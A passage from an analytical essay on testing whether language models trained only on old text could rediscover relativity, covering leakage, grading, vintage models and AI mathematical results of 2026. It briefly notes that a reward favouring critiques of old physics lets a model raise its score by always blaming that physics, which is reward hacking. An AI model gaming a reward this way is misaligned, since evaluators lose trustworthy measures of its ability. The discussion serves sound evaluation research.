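Requiring a correct equation is a stricter standard, but still not strict enough. Poincaré's transformations of June 1905 are formally equivalent to Einstein's, so he would have passed the protocol's test for special relativity. Ginoux would say that he deserved to pass. Anyone who thinks the decisive step was giving up true time needs a test that also requires that step. In general relativity, a system that wrote down many candidate equations might include the right one without recognizing it, much as Einstein did in 1912.

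A better criterion is a derivation from stated assumptions, together with a prediction that older theories don't make. For special relativity, the system could predict that a clock carried around a loop will fall behind one that stayed put. For general relativity, it would have to predict that the sun bends light by 1.75 arcseconds and explain why the answer isn't half that. Predicting only that the sun bends light wouldn't be enough, because Soldner had done that with Newton's theory in 1804.

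The protocol is also too strict in ending the test as soon as the system asserts that a wrong answer is right. Einstein would have failed in 1913 with his incorrect *Entwurf* equations. Testers should set a limit on time and computing, and let the system retract answers and try again until it reaches that limit.

### How later knowledge gets in

Much temporal leakage starts with a wrong date. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Library catalogues also contain mistakes, and editors add footnotes to old texts. *SciTBERT* (2026), which describes a family of science models with a separate cutoff for each year, dates each text by the latest time it could have been produced. For old books, this cautious rule would discard some good material but exclude the 1960 edition.

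Software then has to turn images of pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems do this more accurately than older programs but sometimes insert modern facts. The older programs make so many errors that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on their output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%.

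Training the model to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge, because ready-made examples come from present-day people and chatbots. Levine and colleagues instead made their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude, to judge their model's answers during further training, and after this training an early version wrote in lists like a present-day website. A modern judge could pass on physics in the same way. If its own training covered relativity and it gives higher scores to answers that fit the theory, the model will gradually learn to produce such answers.

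The 1913 model's developers were stricter, accepting an answer as a training example only if its words came from a particular document published before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote questions to go with the first thousand answers, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the cutoff.

Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about events after its cutoff. But a model that remembers few events from before the cutoff will pass this check even if later text leaked into its training data. For a physics test, it would help to also ask about later physics unrelated to the target discovery. For example, a model with a 1911 cutoff should not know the word "isotope", because Frederick Soddy introduced it in 1913.

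### What the archive leaves out

Even perfectly dated text contains some hindsight, because later interests affect which texts people keep. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future" on the past. In a forum thread, gwern warned of a strong bias, since libraries may have kept and digitised some documents precisely because those documents anticipated relativity.

The effect should be small for major journals, since libraries tend to scan whole volumes, including papers that led to no further progress. It is probably much larger for letters and lecture notes. Archivists collected Einstein's, but few people kept those of physicists whose theories failed. Publishers also reprint and translate work that proved right, and a model learns a text better when it appears many times in the training data.

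Developers can reduce this bias by using complete runs of journals such as the *Annalen*, keeping only one copy of each work, and leaving out letters unpublished at the time. But they can't recover what was never written down. Evans's example is practical engineering knowledge in 1800, little of which got into manuals.

### A ladder of cutoffs

A pass or a failure is hard to interpret with a single cutoff. A series of models with later and later cutoffs would show which steps are within reach. *SciTBERT* trains a new model for each year, with its own vocabulary of word fragments, but these models only fill in missing words and could not write out a theory. Evans suggests saving compute by training one model on text up to the earliest cutoff, then training a copy of it on later text.

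For general relativity, the dates at which the ingredients came into print suggest four cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Next step | Evidence that the system has taken it | Who took it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | Connect gravity with acceleration | Lower clocks run slow by gh/c² | Einstein |
| End of 1911 | Use the metric as the gravitational field | A reason why rods and clocks near a mass don't fit a flat geometry | Einstein, with Grossmann's help |
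| End of 1913 | Find the right field equations | Mercury's 43 arcseconds with nothing adjusted, and light bending of 1.75 | Einstein; Hilbert came close |
| October 1915 | The same | The same | The same |

The last two models would differ only in that the October 1915 model's training data would include two more years of published work on the wrong equations. If it did much better, that would support Janssen and Renn's view that those years were useful.

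The testers should let each model go as far as it can and grade every step. If the models are discovering the theory, those with later cutoffs should succeed more often, because more of the ingredients were in print by then. Leaked knowledge would help the early models too, so if the 1906 model found the field equations as often as the 1913 one, a leak would be the most likely explanation.

The last column gives a baseline, because Abraham, Nordström, Mie and Hilbert could read the same literature as the model. A model that fails at the first step has done no worse than any physicist of the time except Einstein. One that fails at the third step has failed to do what Hilbert nearly did in a few months.

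Failure could also mean that the model is too weak to do physics. Evans estimates that a modern model might need 50 trillion words, roughly a thousand times as much text as the 1913 model had. He suggests that a weak model trained on clean text could write paraphrases for training a stronger one, which would add more text but no new facts. Levine and colleagues used a good control, a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing but trained on today's web. If the twin can't derive general relativity even when given Einstein's assumptions, the older model's failure isn't evidence about whether the theory could have been derived from what was known at the time.

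The test should also include ideas that looked promising and were wrong. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier attributed Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, later called Vulcan. This was reasonable, since he had predicted Neptune in the same way. A commenter in the forum thread suggested that a model might develop all the mathematics of general relativity and still treat Mercury's orbit as evidence of Vulcan.

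N-rays, a different sort of dead end, were a supposed new form of radiation that René Blondlot announced in 1903. Other French scientists said they saw them too, until Robert Wood showed in 1904 that they did not exist. A model trained only on text from before 1904 could not have read Wood's paper, so it would have to doubt the rays by itself, or at least propose a way to check them. A system that rejects established physics whenever it meets a strange result will occasionally find relativity, but it will also produce a theory of N-rays, so testers need to count false discoveries as well as real ones.

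### Judges who know the answer

Anyone who judges these answers will know relativity and may read it into a vague sentence. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes 2% of worthless answers. If a system makes 100 attempts and all are worthless, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

One striking answer out of a hundred is therefore almost no evidence. This judge would pass seven or more worthless answers in only about one in 250 such tests, so seven passes would be evidence that some of the answers had merit. But readers can only calculate this if the researchers report every attempt. Requiring a second judge to agree would reduce the error rate to 0.04% if the two made independent mistakes, but two people with the same hindsight will probably make some of the same mistakes.

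Testers can measure the judge's error rate by mixing in unlabelled passages from physicists who did not have the theory, such as Cohn or Abraham. They can also ask the system to choose one of its hundred answers as final. This is closer to what a discoverer has to do, since Einstein lost three years by rejecting the right candidate.

Repeated attempts by developers cause the same problem on a larger scale. Developers know that Hassabis's target is general relativity, so they could keep adjusting the training text and the prompts until a model produced it, without showing the model anything Einstein wrote. Keeping the target secret makes this harder, as Benrimoh and his colleagues recognise. But famous breakthroughs are few, and developers could prepare for most of them. A test with a dozen targets of varying fame would be more convincing, especially if the testers fixed the prompts and pass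 marks in advance.

### Cheaper tests

Training a strong vintage model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use existing models. The cheapest is to tell a modern model to forget everything after the cutoff, but this works badly. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that it is especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes the failure to models' inability to judge the date of what they know, and proposes a system that uses only claims it has verified as predating the cutoff. That might work for forecasting, but it would not make a relativity test fair. Nearly every ingredient of special relativity was in print by June 1905, so a model could use hindsight to pick the right ones and every claim would still pass the date check.

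Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, tried disguising the problems in 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference by having a language model rewrite each abstract as a problem without its solution. Another model proposed a solution and revised it until two critics accepted it. Solving a problem was evidently a much looser standard than finding the published solution. The best system solved over 70% of the problems, according to a model that acted as judge, but matched the published solution at most 19% of the time. When the researchers changed the judge, the best system's success rate rose from 74% to 84%, while its rate of matching hardly changed.

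Twenty human experts also compared solutions to newer problems without knowing which were the models'. They preferred the models' solutions to the published ones in 73.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But the experts agreed only slightly more than chance on whether a solution solved the problem, scoring 0.16 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Nobody built or tested the models' proposals, so some may not work.

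Two of the examples concern recombination. One problem was to design a memory system for hierarchical data. Two models independently found the published answer, which used a curved geometry called hyperbolic space. Researchers already used that geometry to represent hierarchies, so the question was a clue to the answer. Another problem was how to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. Neither model produced the published answer, which borrowed from the way computer chips start on likely next instructions before knowing whether they will need them.

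An abstract for a conference version of AInstein describes an alternative, in which Mishra and colleagues disguise landmark discoveries by removing the technical terms and presenting each one as a puzzle. This seems less promising for relativity, because a model that has read many accounts of Einstein's lift thought experiment will probably recognise it even without the word "gravity".

Wolf suggests testing models on discoveries that should be too recent to appear in their training data. Researchers can then use the strongest models, but recent cutoffs are imprecise. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found signs of leakage around GPT-5.5's cutoff, and scientists often discuss results before publishing them. Researchers usually check for leaks by testing whether scores fall on questions from after the cutoff. But *Test of Time* (2025) found no such fall in eight models on questions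 from 26 months of mathematics and physics research, so the check may not be very sensitive. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues avoid imprecise cutoffs by training their own models only on text from before a fixed date. They describe these models' forecasts as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable. A discovery test with such models would also give a lower bound, since a stronger model might succeed where theirs failed.

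Another option is to remove a discovery from a model that already knows it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes deleting a result, along with every paraphrase, supporting lemma and chain of reasoning that leads to it, and then asking the model to derive it again. Yang has not yet run the experiment, but would begin with theorems and algorithms because a computer can check the answers. Current unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. Relativity would be very hard to delete because particle physics, astronomy and satellite navigation all use it. Yang's rule would also delete anything from which the theory follows. For special relativity, that might include the Lorentz transformations, which were published before Einstein's paper.

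Tests on unsolved problems avoid the worst kind of leakage, because there is no answer to leak. Benrimoh and his colleagues suggest them as a second stage. 张 reports that AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The AI could not have remembered the solution, but Erdős had supplied the question and mathematicians could check the proof. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which King describes, aims more broadly for AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. Judging that quality can take a long time, as it did with Planck's formula. In physics, a quicker test would require the system to name a measurement in advance and predict how far off the current theory will be.

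## What models trained only on old text have rediscovered

By late 2026, developers had trained at least half a dozen vintage language models, and none had rediscovered a scientific theory. Michael Hla made the most direct attempt to get quantum theory and relativity from one, but at best it produced an occasional suggestive sentence. Other developers have mostly tested their models on general knowledge, programming and events after their training cutoffs. Those results are also relevant to physics because they show how capable these models are in general.

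### Machina Mirabilis

Hla calls his project Machina Mirabilis and the models GPT-1900. They have 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the basic version learned from 22 billion tokens of English text. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, Hla then trained the model on physics texts and on examples of physics answers. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, a modern language model scored them, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The questions presented observations such as black-body radiation and radioactive decay, and the model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain them.

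Another of the observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. 张 reports that the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905, but the model did not develop the idea. Most of its answers failed because they imitated the wording of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena to each other.

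Even the good answer may draw heavily on the training text. In 1897 George Stokes argued that X-rays are a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether. J. J. Thomson suggested in a 1904 book that the front of a light wave is grainy, like bright specks on a dark background. Both men wrote in English, and a model that had learned Stokes's account of X-rays could have produced the answer by applying it to light, which would be a modest recombination. Neither Stokes nor Thomson had Einstein's main claim, that each quantum carries an energy of hν. Einstein used that claim to predict that the energy of the fastest electrons rises linearly with the frequency of the light, which does not follow from the idea of independent pulses alone.

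Thomson's book came out after 1900, but Hla did not limit all his models to earlier text. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the version underlying the physics models, the extra physics texts ran up to 1905. Planck's radiation formula and energy elements were in print by then, although his own papers were in German. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* adds that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". Hla built a separate series of models, with its own base model, to avoid this.

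Later text could still get through his filter. The filter rejected any document that contained an unmistakably modern word, such as "photon" or "spacetime", or five or more explicit references to years after 1900. A 1903 physics book with four such references and only the vocabulary of its time could pass if its catalogue date was wrong.

The prompts gave the model later interpretations of experiments as well as their results. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not make them faster. He did not see this as a contradiction of the wave theory, although textbooks now present it as one. He supposed that the electrons already had their speed inside the atom and that light merely released them, and most physicists accepted this explanation for years. A prompt that presents the photoelectric effect as a contradiction therefore gives the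 model a conclusion that Lenard himself had not drawn.

Hla's prompts for general relativity described Einstein's lift, so a model that answered that gravity and acceleration are equivalent would only have restated the question. To show more, it would have had to derive a consequence, such as the slowing of clocks.

The reinforcement learning, like the prompts, favored answers that faulted the old physics. Since the questions were about why the old physics fails, the model could raise its score by blaming it every time. N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist, would make a good control. If the model revised the theory of light when given a description of N-rays, its remarks about independent pulses would deserve less credit.

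Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test. That is probably a little above its true ability, because Hla published the model from the point in training where its score peaked. As a made-up example, if random variation moves scores by about 0.05 either way and a developer compares ten equally good versions, the highest score will on average be nearly 0.08 above their true level. Choosing a maximum always has this effect. Hla also chose between versions, naming version 11 the best of the series.

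Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900 but learned from about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers. Comparing the two would be a first step towards testing a series of models with successive cutoffs. But GPT-1905 was trained on almost twice as much text, so if it did better at relativity, the reason might be exposure to Lorentz's theory of electrons or simply better general language ability from the extra text.

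### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's model, talkie, is much larger, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American works published before then are in the public domain.

Relativity and most of quantum mechanics are within talkie's training period, so it can't rediscover them. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute. They have not yet reported an attempt at any of the three. Turing's paper would be harder to rediscover than its date suggests, because he built on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and a model with a 1930 cutoff would have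 to work out some of Gödel's results too.

They have measured how improbable later events are under the model, using nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". This measure, called surprise, is given in bits per byte of text, and each extra bit halves the text's probability. A rise of 0.2 bits per byte therefore makes a 100-byte description 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable.

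Surprise increased after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One would hope for this pattern, but it mixes two effects. Later events are harder to predict from text up to 1930, and journalists also describe them with newer words. The word "astronaut", for example, would make a sentence surprising even if the event it described were predictable.

The test closest to discovery was in programming. Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few short programs in Python, a language first released in 1991, and asked it to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This standard is lenient, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve the problem 63% of the time. Even so, talkie did far worse than a model trained on the web, although vintage models slowly improved as they got bigger.

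All of talkie's correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write one that decodes it. The model copied the program and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies an example and changes one character will sometimes make the right change by chance, and with 100 attempts, a computer can test them all and keep the one that works.

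Some later text did leak into the training data, but it can't explain the programming results, because text from the 1940s wouldn't teach a model Python. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several of his New Deal laws. The larger model can produce some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If text about the United Nations got in, text about early computers may have too, which would spoil a test on Turing's paper.

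### TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its developers had only 54 billion tokens of text, so they trained on it about two and a half times. They name the relativity test as one possible use, but they focused on building the model and checking it for leaks of later information.

The check started with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Each vintage model was then asked about the 1,744 that a modern model could date and explain. Under the looser of two marking rules, a model had to add something correct to the description in the question but did not have to give the year. The version of TypewriterLM with the most training in answering questions did this for 20.3% of events up to 1913 and 0.6% of later ones. For talkie, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

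These leakage rates may understate how many later events the training text covers, because the models also fail to recall most of what they were supposed to learn. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as permitted ones, its training text covers about 3% (0.6/20.3) of the later events, or around 35 events rather than the seven it recalled. The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. Both estimates are rough, since a fluent guess can satisfy the looser rule, while an event that the training text mentions only once is harder to recall than one it mentions often.

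The developers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to later volumes of long-running series. One was about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many physics journals are also long-running series. The *Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798, so a 1920 volume could leak a discussion of curved spacetime into the training data in the same way.

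TypewriterLM's training text is also older on average than its cutoff suggests, because most of it dates from 1800 to 1900. The model's surprisal at events starts to rise shortly before the cutoff, as you would expect if relatively little of its training text came from the final years. Those years matter most for a test on relativity, because several of the theory's main ingredients were published then.

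TypewriterLM, however, shows that developers can train a model to answer questions without having a modern model write the answers. Hla tuned GPT-1900 on answers that modern models had written freely. *A Language Model from 1913* compares the two models on 376 requests that a person from the period could have answered. A modern judge preferred TypewriterLM in up to 46.5% of the comparisons. Its training method therefore came close to matching GPT-1900's, though TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, which should have given it an advantage.

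Ranke-4B is a family of models by the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth and three colleagues. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes the models as having 4 billion parameters each, 80 billion tokens of training text, and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The family could be used to test rediscovery at successive cutoffs. Even the earliest cutoff is too late for special relativity and the equivalence principle, but the models could be tested on the last steps of general relativity and, at the later cutoffs, on nuclear physics and computing. The project has not yet released results on any of these.

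### Failures that a stronger model might not repeat

The developers of TypewriterLM gave several models multiple-choice science questions from American schools. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
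| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. These scores are from the base model, before Hla trained it in physics, and some of the questions concern things no one knew in 1900. But a few extra rounds of training seem unlikely to have given it a physicist's level of skill.

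GPT-1900's failure to produce relativity is very weak evidence about whether the decisive step was in the literature of 1900. It would have failed almost every time in either case, even if a sufficiently strong model would have assembled relativity from that literature.

Modern tests make vintage models look weaker than they are. The same developers had a modern model rewrite about 2,000 everyday descriptions, each with four possible endings, in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". On descriptions with suitable topics but modern wording, talkie scored 51.2% and Qwen3-4B scored 66.2%. On the rewritten ones, talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0%. Unfamiliar English therefore explains most of the gap between them on this test, though talkie has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

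Levine and colleagues found something similar when they compared talkie with its modern twin. The twin did better on knowledge questions, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were close in basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

A feature in *Nature* that September, which 张 summarises, concluded more broadly that AI is still far from a breakthrough like Einstein's. Zahavy attributes this to language models' lack of abduction. He may be right, but Hla's experiment only weakly supports him, because GPT-1900 also lacks much more ordinary abilities.

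Better evidence comes from an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's mechanics, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravitation. According to 张, the model learned something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong, whereas Newton found a single law for every system.

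That model is more like Farr's tables of cholera deaths than a physicist's library, because it had data about orbits but no written physics. A system that only has to predict positions well also gains little by preferring one law to many. Mullainathan therefore thinks a successful system will need existing human knowledge, data from the real world and an ability to manipulate mathematical objects. The vintage models have little beyond the existing human knowledge. He would also judge a system's theories on how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as how accurately they predict.

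### How much old text there is

A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. By this rule, talkie's 260 billion tokens suit a model of 13 billion parameters. Hla's 22 billion tokens would suit a model of 1.1 billion, a third the size of the one he trained, and TypewriterLM's 54 billion would suit one of 2.7 billion. Training on the same text again helps, but less than new text would.

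Other languages have even less old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a search that collected practically everything in Polish from 1800 to 1918 that the Internet Archive could supply. The collection came to 6.7 billion tokens, enough for a model of about 340 million parameters. The developer checked a sample by hand and found that 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct.

Cleaning the text causes a further problem for physics. TypewriterLM's developers discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols because bad scans produce many of these, but so do equations. The Polish project dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were made of letters, and those lines contained 52% of all the digits in the text. Such rules make sense for a model meant to write prose. But a model meant to find Einstein's field equations should learn from physics papers with their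 mathematics intact, so its developers would probably have to transcribe the important journals by hand.

Copyright limits the text available for training models with later cutoffs. For *GPT-1964*, Hla used books only up to 1922 and relied on newspapers for the next four decades. He warns that the model is "mostly useless" because it writes everything in the style of a newspaper. Anyone who wants to test whether a model could discover the structure of DNA, as scientists did in 1953, would need permission to use the scientific journals of the 1940s.

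Models trained only on text from before 1931 could still be made larger. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which by the same rule would suit a model of at least 50 billion parameters. In April 2026 they hoped to release a model that summer on the level of GPT-3 (2020), but in September their website still described it as a plan. They expect a model trained on the full trillion tokens to be about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Even that model would be much weaker than the AI systems that began to solve open problems in mathematics in 2026.

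## What kind of steps AI discoveries have taken so far

Unsolved problems have no answers that could have leaked into training data, so they test today's strongest models more fairly than relativity does. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians have since written about where the ideas came from.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, ignoring points near the edge, each point is one unit from four others if the unit is the grid spacing, but from 32 others if the unit is √1105 times the spacing. This is because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23²), and each way gives eight directions.

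Bigger grids allow better choices, but the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that a grid was close to the best arrangement, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by finding an infinite family of arrangements with what OpenAI calls a polynomial improvement. In these arrangements, the number of partners per point grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, so it eventually exceeds the grid's, however small that power is.

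Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace its crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to three earlier groups of number theorists. One group, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, showed in 1964 that certain towers of number systems, each containing the one before, never end. The connection to geometry is that the points of a square grid also form a number system, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b. A number theorist could have seen the grid as the simplest of many such systems and tried others.

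Alon and colleagues named these sources after they had seen the proof, so their qualifier "at least in retrospect" matters. Scientific American reports that the tools were not new but that their use on this problem appears to be. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". By this account, the disproof was a recombination of existing tools that was hard to find, since geometers had worked on the problem for eighty years.

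They had also mostly believed Erdős, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI has an advantage here because it can work for longer in unpromising directions without being overwhelmed. But several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new insights that apply elsewhere. Still, Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt calling the counterexample the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

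### Two refutations in one month

The next example, from computer science, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "x or y or not z" can all hold at once, where each variable is either true or false. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers adopted it widely because it implied that many other problems are hard too.

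In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, apart from smaller factors and a constant in the exponent, is

2^(n log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks to zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, and the hypothesis fails. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables. The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the method that existing programs use.

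Anthropic published its own refutation shortly after OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. The paper's 92 references include three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the 1840s, and a 1992 method for imitating random choices. In a 2024 reference, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that a conjecture about tensors and a relative of the Exponential Time Hypothesis can't both be true. Some of the references are background, so the algorithm had fewer than 92 ingredients. But the list shows that most of the mathematics was already in print and that some researchers already had reason to question assumptions of this type.

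Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. The search was therefore much longer than the result. Similarly, Einstein needed eight years to reach the equations of general relativity, which fit on one line.

The two laboratories' refutations are a multiple by the usual definition, and Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. They are less independent than discoveries by two people usually are, though. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus, but the laboratories' models have more in common: they learned from much of the same public text, have similar designs, and went through similar training. The laboratories also choose targets from the same short list of famous problems.

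We can't tell from one shared success how much this matters. Suppose two laboratories try the same hundred problems and each solves ten. They will have one solution in common on average if their successes are independent, but almost ten if their models are nearly copies of each other. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know which problems each model failed on as well as which it solved.

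Merton took multiples, in which several people make the same discovery independently, as evidence that the discovery was ripe. Here, they suggest that the refutation was ripe for AI systems of a certain strength. If one of the laboratories had not existed, the refutation would probably have come only days or weeks later. People had not found it in 27 years, which suggests they would have needed much longer without AI.

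Independence is also hard to judge when mathematicians and laboratories talk to each other. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating and that OpenAI denied them all. Related work had already been published. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder to look for a breakdown in a simpler set of equations, according to Quanta Magazine. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

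### The Riemann hypothesis

The famous problem in that title is the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof Alpöge announced on the same day. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is 78,628, so the error is 130. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, whose zeros control the error. He thought all the zeros lie on a single vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

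Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The central idea comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov needed to show that an equation has few solutions. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, even if you count repeated zeros separately, as with x², which is zero twice at x = 0. If you can build one that is zero ten times at every solution, the equation has at most ten solutions. The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity, and you check it by differentiating. Whole numbers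 have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so mathematicians could not simply copy Stepanov's argument.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. A chain of lifts can serve the same purpose as many repeated zeros. For primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Alpöge gives this choice of length as an example that will astonish other mathematicians.

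The chain produces an upper bound on a sum over primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes this bound as the one hard estimate and the rest as well understood. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum above the bound somewhere, so no zeros lie there. The zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line, so there are none to the left either.

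Some of the ingredients were very recent. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a determinant that OpenAI had just published among hundreds of AI results. A model with a September knowledge cutoff would have lacked it. In August, a colleague at Anthropic had asked Claude to attack the hypothesis directly. Claude failed, but it drew on decades of earlier work to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

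Mathematicians who have looked at the proof mostly remark on how much existing mathematics it uses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Terence Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to symmetry. Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

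That work began almost at once. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that reduces the hard estimate to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on later simplifications. Neither derives the hard estimate, whose full derivation so far exists only in Lean. The proof is certainly correct, but it is too early to say whether its main idea will look like a clever extension of Stepanov's or the start of a new subject.

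It is also unclear how much of the idea was Claude's. Alpöge chose the problem, spent months working on mathematics with Claude, and steered it towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him. Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the 3-SAT algorithm is.

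### The mathematical results on the four measures

| | Unit distances | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open since | 1946 | 1999 | 1859 |
| Ingredients in print | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all, one of them for only six weeks |
| Belief given up | Grids are close to the best | 3-SAT needs exponential time | None |
| Lead over the next laboratory | Months (a guess) | Days or weeks | Months (a guess) |
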